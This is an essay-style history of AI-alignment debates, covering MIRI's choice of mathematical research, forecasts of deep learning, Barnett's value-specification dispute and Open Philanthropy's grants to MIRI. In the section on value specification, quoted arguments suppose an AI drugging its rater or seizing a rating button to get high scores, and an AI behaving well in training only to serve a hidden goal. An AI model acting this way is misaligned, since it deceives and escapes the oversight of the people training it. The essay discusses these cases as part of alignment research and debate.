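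The prediction about computing power is a better test because Yudkowsky was more specific. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which fairly describes how deep learning took off in 2012. Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that people can now run a language model on a laptop, but the models that fit on a laptop in 2023 were much weaker than the best ones and could not go on learning as a person does.

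Judgments about who was right also change as new AI systems appear. When DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in 2017 without studying any human games, Yudkowsky took it as evidence that human knowledge matters little. By 2023 the most general systems were language models trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which fit Hanson's view better.

Neither man bet on neural networks in the passages that 1a3orn collected. One person even argued in reply that Hanson's views implied deep learning could not work, because Hanson thought AI would need a lot of separate engineering for different skills. 1a3orn's score helps judge which of the two had the better general picture in 2008, but it does not show that anyone foresaw deep learning.

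### Jacob Cannell's essay of 2015

In June 2015, Jacob Cannell made the case for neural networks on LessWrong itself, in a post titled *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that most of the brain is a general learning system that acquires its particular skills from experience. Many LessWrong members thought of it instead as a collection of specialized parts that had evolved for particular jobs. If Cannell was right, engineers could build a general learner, give it enough computing power and train it, rather than design hundreds of mental modules. Deep learning was already heading in that direction.

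LessWrong members also argued about what machine learning meant for MIRI's mathematics. One wrote that someone could expect people to build very capable AI without much mathematics and still see mathematics as the best hope of finding a safer way, because they thought the result would otherwise probably be disastrous. A critic replied that the danger from a real system depends on how it falls short of the perfectly rational agents in MIRI's theorems, which nobody can learn without knowing how the system works.

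Later in the exchange, another member compared AI to flight. He wrote that people had known the basic theory of lift and drag for almost a century by 1900, and that the Wright brothers succeeded by experimenting and watching how birds turned. He expected machine learning to produce AGI in much the same way.

A theorist who shared that expectation could still have chosen theory, for the reason given at the start of the exchange. MIRI may have been wrong about neural networks, but that would explain its choice only if a better forecast would have changed its mind about what mathematics could do.

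The charge of ignoring plain signs also depends on the year, and it is weak for 2008. The commenter who was following neural networks at the time recalls that even Schmidhuber had little more to show for them than winning a contest on simple handwritten digits, and the 2009 survey supports this recollection. The charge is stronger after the ImageNet result of 2012, and by mid-2015 a member of MIRI's own forum had set out the argument in a long essay. But it was only one essay, and its readers could not have known that it would turn out better than other confident essays about the future of AI.

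### Why correct forecasts are easy to find afterwards

People remember Legg because he seems to have been right, and few now look up forecasters from 2009 who were wrong. Suppose that in 2008 a thousand people guessed at random which of ten methods would produce general AI and in which of ten decades. About ten of them would get both right by luck. Suppose another five got both right through real insight. Someone looking back would find about fifteen correct forecasts, a third of them from people with insight. A reader in 2008 would have faced more than a thousand forecasts without knowing which would turn out to be correct.

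A correct early forecast therefore shows that someone could have held a view at the time, but not that it was the reasonable view to hold. The writer who confused Legg with Leike admires Legg and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also forecast AI from the growth of computing power, but thinks dozens of others made forecasts that failed. He says that even if he had known about the two men's forecasts at the time, he should have given them only a little credence. One reply to 1a3orn compares some predictions to astrology, because the people who make them are skilled at writing things that later readers will take as correct.

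Legg was probably not just lucky. He kept the same central date for about ten years, gave his reasons, and then helped found a company to work on the problem. But the date of his main forecast has not arrived yet. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that he now gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an AI that can handle the mental tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would match even exceptional human achievements, three to six years later. In 2009 he wrote only "roughly human level", which could mean either.

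Critics of MIRI can make their case without showing that anyone foresaw deep learning, because a research group can prepare for several methods without knowing which will succeed. If it was reasonable in 2013 to give neural networks a 20% chance of leading to AGI, that justified some effort to make them safe. But it is hard to find support for the 20% figure in documents from the time. One LessWrong member says that in 2016 he would have given about a 20% chance that simply making existing learning systems larger would lead to AGI. When someone questioned him, he added that he had probably not thought hard enough then to make his beliefs consistent, and that academic colleagues had discouraged such ideas.

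### The email thread from 2017

Another LessWrong commenter writes that in early 2017 he explained to several MIRI staff why neural networks were "obviously going to be AGI by 2027". He says they were not convinced and that he thought much less of them afterwards. He also says he can produce an email thread from after the conversation.

He is a fairly believable witness because he admits his own mistakes. He says he used to think concerns about alignment were stupid, and that he now cringes at how easy he expected the problem to be. He also says that Dario Amodei, like him, saw what was coming.

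If he published the full thread, with its dates and replies, it could show that he made the prediction before the first transformer paper appeared in June 2017, and that particular people at MIRI read it. It might also show what they said against it, which would be more useful than another correct forecast. The staff may have had a good objection, or they may have thought neural networks would succeed but MIRI's work was still worth doing.

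The thread would show what he wrote to them after the conversation, not what was said during it. It also would not show that the prediction was obvious. MIRI's staff may have heard other confident predictions that year, and people have little reason to publish an email thread about one that failed. The prediction also runs to 2027, and people still disagree about what would count as AGI.

The email thread cannot explain why MIRI chose theory, because MIRI had made mathematics its main work in April 2013, nearly four years before the conversation. At most, the emails could show that some MIRI staff were slow to change their minds. Even that conclusion needs care, because MIRI had published a research agenda on machine learning in 2016.

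## What did early writers claim about specifying human values?

In October 2023, Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that MIRI's theorists had overestimated how hard it would be to specify human values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he quoted MIRI's writing from 2007 to 2017 and concluded that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to solving a problem that MIRI had called hard and unsolved. Yudkowsky, Soares and their long-time colleague Rob Bensinger all replied that he had misread them.

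This dispute depends less on memory than the others do, because the old texts are online and both sides quote them. The two sides still disagree about what the texts meant.

### What Barnett claimed

MIRI's writers used the term "value identification" for the problem that interested Barnett, and described it as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguishing them from non-valuable outcomes". Barnett understood a solution to be a function that takes any outcome and returns a number for how good it is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would judge. People could then give the function to a machine that maximizes whatever function it is given.

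Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to being such a function. It usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what people meant rather than what they literally said. He expected people would soon be able to show a similar model almost any outcome and ask whether it was good or bad.

He thought that MIRI should now expect alignment to be easier than it had previously thought. He did not claim that MIRI had expected AIs to be too stupid to understand human values. He called that a straw man, and he asked readers to remember this disclaimer even if they forgot the rest of the post. He also did not claim that GPT-4 cared about people or that value identification was completely solved.

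### Knowing, specifying and caring

Barnett claimed that MIRI had thought it would be hard to build an AI that honestly tells people what they value, as well as one that wants them to have it, and that GPT-4 was nearly the first kind. An AI that merely knows what people value might lie about it or stay silent, so they couldn't use its knowledge as a guide. An AI that tells them honestly still might not care whether they get what they value, just as an appraiser can tell a family what their paintings are worth without caring whether they keep them.

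Early writers usually imagined an AI that chose its actions by a rule like this:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,\right]$$

For each possible action *a*, the machine predicts the likely outcomes, scores them with the function *U*, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The machine could predict people's values perfectly and still use a *U* that ignores them. Programmers have specified human values if they can supply a *U* that scores outcomes as people would. The machine cares about those values only if it uses that *U* to choose its actions, instead of pursuing another goal it picked up in training.

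### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought prediction was straightforward in theory, but that shaping a machine's preferences was hard. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes that second task bigger: people have to get something large and detailed into the AI's preferences, not just its beliefs. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build it but give no reason to think anyone can.

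Barnett pointed out that this mostly answered a claim he had said he wasn't making. The two men argued again in 2024. Yudkowsky said that even a perfect black box for rating outcomes would leave alignment too hard, because nobody knows how to point an AI at anything, including the box. He added that the box would have to exist physically. If it were a person pressing a button, the AI might learn to get high ratings by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that specifying values could be easier than MIRI had said, even if aiming an AI at them was still hard. He was also more hopeful that people could keep control of the ratings, partly because judging an answer tends to be easier than producing one.

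Soares had trouble seeing why Barnett thought GPT-4's ethical answers mattered. He eventually guessed that Barnett meant values had proved easier to extract from human data than MIRI expected, and Barnett agreed that this was close. Soares then argued that the hard part had always been finding something that would still be good after a very powerful machine had optimized it as far as possible, rather than knowing to call an ambulance for a woman in labour.

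A model could pass nearly any ordinary test of its judgement and still be unsafe to maximize. Suppose it rates a million plans and agrees with people about all but 1,000 of them. Someone who checks 100 plans at random has about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. But if ten of the 1,000 misjudged plans are disasters that the model rates above everything else, a machine that picks the highest-rated plan will always pick a disaster.

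Soares also said that choosing a good target was less than a fifth of the problem. He had often begun by explaining how fragile values are because most audiences needed to hear that first. He then moved on to "indirection", which means designing the AI to work out what people want instead of giving it a list. On this account, the prominence of specification in MIRI's talks reflects the order in which he taught the subject, not how difficult he thought each part was.

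Bensinger came to see why Barnett distinguished a usable value function from mere skill with language, but he did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. He expected it to be harder to make an AI care about human values than to make it know them. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, because its predictions fail, but an AI with bad preferences can be just as good at astrophysics. 1a3orn, who had scored the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson, objected that trainers can make reality bite back against bad preferences too, by rewarding good behaviour in as many examples as they like. Bensinger answered that an AI with an unrelated goal might behave well in training because it had worked out that this would serve the goal. Trainers could not then distinguish it from an AI with the right goal by its behaviour in training.

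These are serious arguments about whether GPT-4 should make anyone more hopeful, but not all of them bear on what MIRI wrote before 2018. Someone could accept them all and still think MIRI used to call specification hard.

### The texts from 2007 to 2013

The oldest text in the dispute is Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), about an imaginary device that brings about whatever outcome its owner describes. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so he wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and the device throws her out of the building. Yudkowsky pointed out that wishing for her to survive would not be enough either, because she might survive with horrible burns. He concluded that a safe wish would have to include all the judgements the device's owner would make. He thought these could in principle be written out in full, but the result would not be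 short.

The story favours Barnett's reading because it is about specification. The device has no beliefs or goals of its own, so the only thing that can fail is the owner's description of what he wants.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the essay. He wrote that its example was not about an AI "literally at all" and that its point was the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest computer program that could reproduce them. The essay supports the second claim, because it used the technical term for that length. Barnett quoted the sentence containing that term in 2023, so it predates the note. The first claim is accurate but doesn't settle much, because Yudkowsky's job in 2007 was to work on Friendly AI, and he said in the same note that the point mattered for what people would need an AI to want.

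Comments from 2007 could help because GPT-4 could not have influenced them. One LessWrong member who reviewed Barnett's post said that readers at the time had understood such essays in much the same way, and told people to read the old comments, but quoted none. Even a clear comment would be evidence only of how one reader understood the essay. A reply from Yudkowsky agreeing with or correcting that reader would be better evidence of what he meant than a note from 2024. The lack of a reply would prove little, because he could not reply to everyone.

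In 2010, a commenter wrote that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Yudkowsky called this well said and hoped to remember the tagline. In the dispute over Barnett's post, people cited this exchange to argue that Yudkowsky had seen language as a major part of the alignment problem. But the commenter was discussing speed. Computers had taken a few decades to get from playing legal chess moves to beating grandmasters, and he doubted that the step from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long. Yudkowsky's approval suggests that he also expected that step to be short, but it does not show how he thought understanding language would affect safety.

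The quotation is exact and the date is right, and it still misled people, because it doesn't include the question the commenter was answering.

Bensinger's essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013) describes an AI that follows its programmers' function exactly. It doesn't care what they intended because they never managed to put their intentions into the function. Barnett reads this essay correctly, but it is also often misread by people who repeat its title to mean that an AI will understand its instructions and disobey them. Bensinger explained that programmers could not just tell a young AI to become friendly once it was clever enough to know what that meant, because somebody would first have to turn that instruction into code. In 2013 Bensinger thought that people would have to write the goal before any machine existed that could help them do it.

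### The texts from 2014 to 2017

Both sides cite MIRI's technical research agenda. According to Bensinger, the first version, from 2014, already made clear that the problem was not an AI's poor grasp of language. In the 2017 version, which Barnett quoted, MIRI wrote that a system could be smart enough to work out its intended goals and still not pursue them. MIRI gave the example of humans, who know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraception anyway. This is clear evidence that, before GPT-4, MIRI distinguished knowing what goals were intended from caring about them.

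But the agenda also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. MIRI wanted machines to learn values from examples, as they learn to recognize cats. It defined the value learning problem as designing an agent to "learn and act according to the preferences of its operators". Barnett reads such passages as being about specifying values, while Soares reads them as being about getting an AI to act on values. Both can find support in the agenda because MIRI did not need to separate the two problems, and its definition combines them.

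Soares's paper on value learning, which Barnett dates to 2016, also contains evidence for both sides. Soares pointed to his warning in the abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". Barnett quoted a later sentence, in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". This sentence is some of Barnett's best evidence, because a model of a human already contains the relevant knowledge, and Soares still expected difficulty in extracting it in a usable form. So in at least one place he treated specification as hard, and as different from understanding. Soares could dispute this reading, since "safely" may mean that the result has to be safe for a powerful machine to pursue.

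In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect alignment to be hard, then told a story about programmers who gave an AI the wrong function. On Arbital, a wiki where he explained many of his ideas about alignment, the page on value identification listed the complexity of value as a central difficulty. According to another Arbital page, making a nice AI would be hard because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". This wording suggests that specifying niceness was considered part of the difficulty, in addition to making the AI care about it.

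Another Arbital page, apparently also by Yudkowsky, set a much higher standard than Barnett's. Meeting it required a function that could take "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and return people's true values "in all [their] glory". According to the page, as of 2017 no formal proposal for how an AI could arrive at such a function had survived criticism. GPT-4, by contrast, works from text and gives roughly the judgements of an ordinary person. One commenter on Barnett's post thought much of the argument arose because Barnett meant the values people report when asked, while MIRI meant something closer to the idealized values of CEV.

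Barnett made the good point in reply that the 2007 essay asked only for the judgements "you would make", so an ordinary person's judgements would be enough. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for much less than an AI with perfect values, such as one that could carry out a single enormous task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. MIRI therefore did not always require "true values in all their glory", if it ever did.

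In his 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. He then said that most of the critical work was in two tasks: designing a good process for learning values, and making sure that the part of the machine that chooses actions was correctly connected to the result of that process. This is close to Barnett's division between specifying values and caring about them.

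Bensinger later explained that the broom example showed how hard it is, even for a small task, to rank possible worlds so that a machine can maximize the ranking without doing serious harm. He said it was never an example of a machine misunderstanding the word "fill". The difficulty of ranking worlds is still a difficulty in specifying a goal, so Bensinger's explanation supports Barnett on what MIRI used to say. It also makes it less likely that GPT-4 had solved the problem, since nobody had shown in 2023 that its judgements were safe to maximize.

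Most of these texts fit Barnett's claim that MIRI considered specifying human values a hard, unsolved problem. They don't fit well with the idea that only getting an AI to care about those values ever seemed difficult. Whether GPT-4 came close to a solution, as Barnett also claims, depends on which standard MIRI had in mind, and the texts differ on that.

### How much an author's later explanation is worth

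Yudkowsky knows things about his 2007 essay that no reader does, such as whom he was arguing with. Another LessWrong member recalled that people at the time really were proposing to make AI safe with an elegant system of ethics, or by having it track smiling faces. An author answering them would dwell on specification even if he thought something else was harder. A reader with only the essay could easily mistake that emphasis for a claim that specification was the hardest problem.

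An explanation like this deserves more weight when a document from before the dispute supports it. Soares checked his abstract, which did support the explanation. In 2013, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that giving an AI the right goals was only about 10% of the work. He made this estimate before GPT-4 existed, so he can't have invented it to explain GPT-4 away. But the estimate doesn't show that he thought that part was easy.

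Later accounts of what an author would have said deserve less weight. Yudkowsky guarantees that if someone had asked him in the old days whether a superintelligence could predict human writing, he would have said yes, which is believable. But nobody seems to have asked him in 2007 whether a much weaker machine that people could safely question would be able to judge outcomes for them. Any answer he gives now is a reconstruction, like those of the students whom Fischhoff and Beyth asked about Nixon's trips. He wrote that "prediction and preference" was how he would *now* describe the distinction.

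Yudkowsky also objected that other people introduced the terms "outer" alignment (roughly, specifying values) and "inner" alignment (roughly, getting an AI to care about them) years after his essay. He is right that critics should not assume he had that division in mind, but the objection also counts against any claim that he was always talking about the "inner" part.

Bensinger's strongest argument about the record is an argument from silence. He said that if MIRI had believed poor language skills were a big part of why alignment was hard, it should be easy to find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so at some point in twenty years. This is reasonable evidence, since both wrote a great deal in public. But it counts only against a straw man of Barnett's claim, and Barnett did find passages to support his actual claim.

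Barnett edited his post, so it needs the same care as Yudkowsky's essay. When Barnett quoted his definition of value identification back to Yudkowsky, it required a function that matched human values "with high fidelity". The post now also describes the problem as specifying a function "that can be optimized safely", which he seems to have added later. It is much harder to argue that GPT-4 nearly meets the newer definition.

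A year later Barnett wrote that he had been careless with his language, and restated one of his main ideas. He now said that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to follow its assigned goal rigidly, to terrible extremes, and that language models do not behave like that. Quotations from three people at MIRI can't establish a claim about a whole forum. His explanation was also later testimony, not a record from the time. He has since gained a stake in the argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds on behalf of their company, Mechanize, to critics who said its work would destroy the world. That is a reason for caution about what he says now, but he had published his evidence two years earlier and anyone can check it.

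### A reader who says "we" changed our minds

A LessWrong member wrote a helpful review of Barnett's post after the argument had died down. The reviewer wrote that "we" had changed our minds between about 2007 and 2023, using the word "we" partly to make MIRI's defenders less defensive. In 2007, the reviewer said, people knew that a superintelligence could turn human values into a convenient form, but they expected it to kill everyone, so this ability was no use to them. By 2023, they had learned that a language model could do something similar without killing anyone.

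This is a later recollection, and the reviewer can't speak for Yudkowsky. But people with hindsight bias usually remember having known all along, while the reviewer remembers having been wrong. The reviewer also admitted having trouble, in middle age, recalling major changes of mind from earlier decades, and suspected that Yudkowsky's defenders had the same trouble.

The account also explains passages that otherwise seem to conflict. Early writers could believe both that a superintelligence would understand human values and that people would have to specify those values without its help, as long as they expected no safe machine to understand them first. The 2010 exchange and Bensinger's 2013 essay both fit this. Bensinger has said that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become as good with language as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science in general. He admitted this failed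 forecast while arguing about whether MIRI had been wrong, which makes him easier to believe. He denied that the forecast had been a reason for thinking alignment was hard.

### Did a mistaken view of values keep the field on theory?

Some critics say that theory-first work spread misleading ideas, including the idea that AIs would rigidly maximize a fixed goal. If MIRI also kept doing mathematics because it wrongly thought values were too hard to specify, GPT-4 would have removed that reason. Barnett largely found that MIRI held this belief, but that does not show that the belief was why it continued. People also still disagree about whether the belief was wrong.

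Much of MIRI's mathematics had little to do with human values. A perfect value function in 2013 would not have solved Soares's diamond problem, whose goal is far easier to describe than what people want, or the Löbian obstacle, which arises whatever goal an AI and its successor share.

In its agenda, MIRI concluded that machines should learn values from data because nobody could write them down, and Barnett draws the same lesson. Someone who took that seriously would have had a reason to experiment with learning systems, so a belief that values are complex does not naturally lead to theoretical work.

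The mistaken forecast about language could more plausibly have discouraged experiments. People who expect machines to understand human concepts only shortly before becoming uncontrollable have little reason to plan tests of how well a weaker machine can judge right and wrong. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky expected something like this, but none of the texts quoted in this dispute show that MIRI gave it as a reason for avoiding experiments. Yudkowsky's later comments suggest that a better forecast might not have changed his mind. He wrote that language models made him slightly more hopeful, but that the success of deep learning was a huge reason for pessimism because nobody understands how the networks reach their answers.

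## What do the funder's records show about support for theory?

MIRI needed funding to continue its mathematical research, and Open Philanthropy's reasons for providing it are unusually well documented. Before Open Philanthropy existed, Holden Karnofsky had refused to recommend MIRI to donors.

### A refusal in 2012

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, which recommends charities, to evaluate the Singularity Institute (MIRI's name at the time). In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong in May 2012, Karnofsky (2012), then GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute.

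He asked readers to imagine that the Institute had designed a Friendly AI and written a formal argument for its safety, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still thought the chance of disaster was over 90%. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that switching the machine on would mean betting the world on a complicated theory nobody had tested. He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography, where people often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in its definition of "secure".

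Karnofsky also thought the Institute had ignored a safer kind of machine, the planner modelled on Google Maps that he later discussed with Yudkowsky in 2013. He called software that only shows people its best option a "tool", and software that acts on that option an "agent". He expected that programmers could build a very intelligent tool, and that it could help so much with designing a Friendly AI that earlier theoretical work would hardly matter.

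Karnofsky had raised a related doubt a year before. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute, said he would like to see research on "tripwires" that shut an AI down if it behaves unexpectedly. Tallinn admitted that it was hard to assess the value of such research so long before anyone needed it. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

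He concluded that, given the Institute's finances, withholding money would probably serve its mission better than donating. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, read a draft and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing. So MIRI's leaders had heard the objection to untested theory by May 2012, almost a year before they made mathematics their main work, though they may have had a good answer to it.

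### Eight years of doubt

By September 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had first come across the idea of AI risk in 2007. It had troubled him most that hardly anyone with relevant expertise seemed worried. He had guessed that the experts had good reasons not to worry and didn't bother to argue, and he thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them.

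He changed his mind as he got to know machine learning researchers, saw how people received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and heard reports of a 2015 safety conference in Puerto Rico. He decided that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so he could have learned very little from the experts' silence.

In August 2026, Wei Dai summarized part of Ngo's history of the field as a charge that Karnofsky had been misled about AGI for eight years (presumably 2007 to 2015). Ngo replied that he mostly didn't blame Karnofsky for that period, but did blame him for making a very similar mistake immediately afterwards.

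The dates in the charge are about right, since they match Karnofsky's own account. But "misled about AGI" makes him sound more dismissive than he was. In an early GiveWell blog post, the writer, probably Karnofsky, described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous and regretted that many people laughed off the subject. The writer's doubts were about donating to the Institute. In the 2012 criticism, too, Karnofsky called reducing risks to humanity's survival a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He did not think AI was harmless, though he doubted the Institute's argument and competence and trusted the experts too much.

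Karnofsky's own memory may be exaggerated in the same direction. In 2016 he wrote that he used to see AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. That is hard to reconcile with the early blog post, if he wrote it. Someone describing a change of mind has a reason to make the old view sound further from the new one. But he may have meant only the narrower problem of giving an AI the right values.

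He also said he had become less insistent on feedback. He used to be pessimistic about any project that couldn't improve by trial and error, but reading about the history of philanthropy had shown him many cases where people did remarkable things mainly by reasoning. This removed part of his 2012 objection to theory, but it did not make his organization enthusiastic about MIRI's theory, as its first grant to MIRI shows.

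### The first grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, but said in its public writeup that it had strong reservations about MIRI's research. Seven computer science professors, one graduate student and Open Philanthropy's own technical advisers had reviewed five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found at least one paper novel and impressive, but Open Philanthropy concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work. It called this conclusion "particularly tentative" and reported that some advisers thought versions of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if researchers pursued them effectively.

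Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway, partly because of MIRI's past work. The writeup credited MIRI with publicly discussing the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001, when very few others gave it much attention. The grant was also for general support, so MIRI could spend it on anything. It is therefore weak evidence that Open Philanthropy valued the mathematics, though good evidence that it valued MIRI.

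### Dewey's estimates

A year later, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment of what he called highly reliable agent design. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this research. No version persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views well, so he evaluated a simpler argument, that people who don't understand how an AI should reason will probably make catastrophic mistakes when building it.

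Dewey thought there was roughly a 25% chance that the research would apply to advanced AI systems. He had looked for cases where a complete set of axioms for an AI had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system, and found none. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI, the best-known theory of this kind, was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered that a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed.

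He was also more doubtful of the research because so few AI researchers championed it. After allowing for this, he estimated a chance of about 20% that it would significantly help people build safe AI, if it matured and little other safety research took place. But other research was taking place, and he was about 75% confident that a different approach, training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, was more promising. This lowered his estimate for MIRI's research to about 10%, the figure he said mattered for decisions.

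If MIRI's research could help only where the other approach fell short, and the two were independent, these numbers would give 20% of the remaining 25%, or 5%. To reach 10%, Dewey would have had to give MIRI's research about a 40% chance of helping in those cases. He did not show his calculation, but a higher chance is consistent with his remark that serious problems with the other approach would make him more optimistic about MIRI's.

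Dewey took seriously an objection to his own reasoning. He believed MIRI had made a very significant advance in the philosophy of decision-making, though few professional philosophers had taken it up. If philosophers could overlook good work because MIRI wrote unusually and worked outside universities, AI researchers could too. He gave this explanation less weight for MIRI's AI research because he knew philosophers who had studied the decision theory closely and admired it, but knew of no comparable group of AI researchers.

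This may be the repeated mistake that Ngo had in mind. Karnofsky had decided in 2016 that no field had real expertise on these risks, and a year later Dewey again treated AI researchers' indifference as evidence. Dewey could reply that he had relied on them to judge whether MIRI's work was good basic science of AI, which they were qualified to do, and not whether AI was dangerous.

Before publishing, Dewey showed a draft of his assessment to colleagues, technical advisers and MIRI. Many of them disagreed with his arguments or his numbers, and some disagreed with each other. He thought it very likely that parts of the assessment were wrong, but he didn't know which, so he published it as "an unambiguous snapshot of my beliefs at a particular point in time". Nate Soares of MIRI called Dewey's account of the case for the research a decent summary, then publicly corrected parts of it.

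Dewey's post is some of the best evidence of what anyone in this dispute believed. Like the students' original estimates that Fischhoff and Beyth kept, it lets people check later memories. He wrote it to inform funding decisions, so careless numbers could have wasted money. He also included his doubts, which people tend to leave out when they retell a decision years later. The post contradicts any later memory that Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's mathematics was worthless. Dewey warned that 1% was too low a chance to give that MIRI's staff were closer to the truth than he was, and he wanted to support enough of the research to find out.

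### One good review

Dewey was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, and thought its size at the time was about right. But in October 2017, a few months after his post, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the first grant.

Open Philanthropy said the main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom one of its close advisers considered outstanding. Logical induction is a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. On balance, its advisers' views still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a stronger case that the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because it was so different from other research.

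Open Philanthropy also gave a reason for the larger grant that was unrelated to mathematics. By then it had made several more grants in AI safety, so it was less worried that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement. This suggests that it had kept the 2016 grant small partly to avoid that impression. Judging by the grant amounts alone would therefore exaggerate how much its opinion of the research had improved.

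### What the public reasons leave out

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) made the harsher charge that, before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy had based its funding on the mistaken views that AGI was probably at least thirty years away and that the chance of AI ruining everything was below 10%. He thought the organization had settled on these views because they pleased its funders and friends. He recalled its staff telling him that two of its reports represented its position. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report put the median date for AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution at about 2050, and Joe Carlsmith's report put the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky asked anyone with contrary evidence to come forward.

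One commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than Yudkowsky described, because many of its staff thought they could do more good in those cases. If so, a published median forecast for AGI is a poor guide to the grants, because a funder can think early AGI is unlikely and still spend most of its money preparing for it.

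Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that discussing short timelines openly would draw others into AI without convincing them of the danger. The commenter named nobody, so outsiders can't check the story. It matters for Dewey's assessment because he had written that MIRI's research was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning systems of the day. If advisers privately expected this in 2017, they had a reason to doubt that MIRI's mathematics would apply, and they might not have put that reason in a public review.

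Publication dates can also make a belief look newer than it was. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, Open Philanthropy published a report on how quickly AI might take off. An engineer who worked on the report said in a comment under Yudkowsky's post that its basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021.

Open Philanthropy also chose its own reviewers, and some of its advisers were very close to Karnofsky. In a 2016 passage that another commenter quoted, Karnofsky said he talked about AI most with three advisers who were close friends of his, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. He added that they were fairly junior and did not represent the field, and that relying on them too heavily might be risky. *Stephen Fowler's Shortform* quotes Open Philanthropy's disclosure that Amodei and Paul Christiano were both advisers, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same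 house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Dewey wrote that the technical advisers' opinion was probably his most important evidence about how AI researchers saw MIRI's work. Amodei and Steinhardt already shared Karnofsky's doubts when they met Yudkowsky in 2013, so their later advice may have been sound, but it was hardly independent support for his opinion. The outside professors are a better check, although Open Philanthropy picked them as well.

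Karnofsky's recent accounts call for more caution than his 2012 post criticizing the Singularity Institute, which he wrote before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic, and he has disclosed that she owns a significant share of it and some equity in OpenAI. He has also said that he doesn't claim the conflict of interest has no effect on his views.

### Did the money move the field?

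Some people think Open Philanthropy pushed AI safety towards machine learning. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026), quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo says that Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, "pushed pretty hard for engagement with the ML ontology", meaning the concepts that machine learning researchers use. He considers this a significant mistake. One could also suspect the opposite, that donors kept the field theoretical by giving MIRI the money to keep operating.

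Both ideas can be checked against the dates and sizes of Open Philanthropy's grants. The table lists its grants to MIRI up to 2020 and three large early grants to groups that worked on machine learning.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | MIRI | $0.5 million |
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2.4 million |
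| October 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million |
| 2019 | MIRI | $2.7 million |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.7 million |

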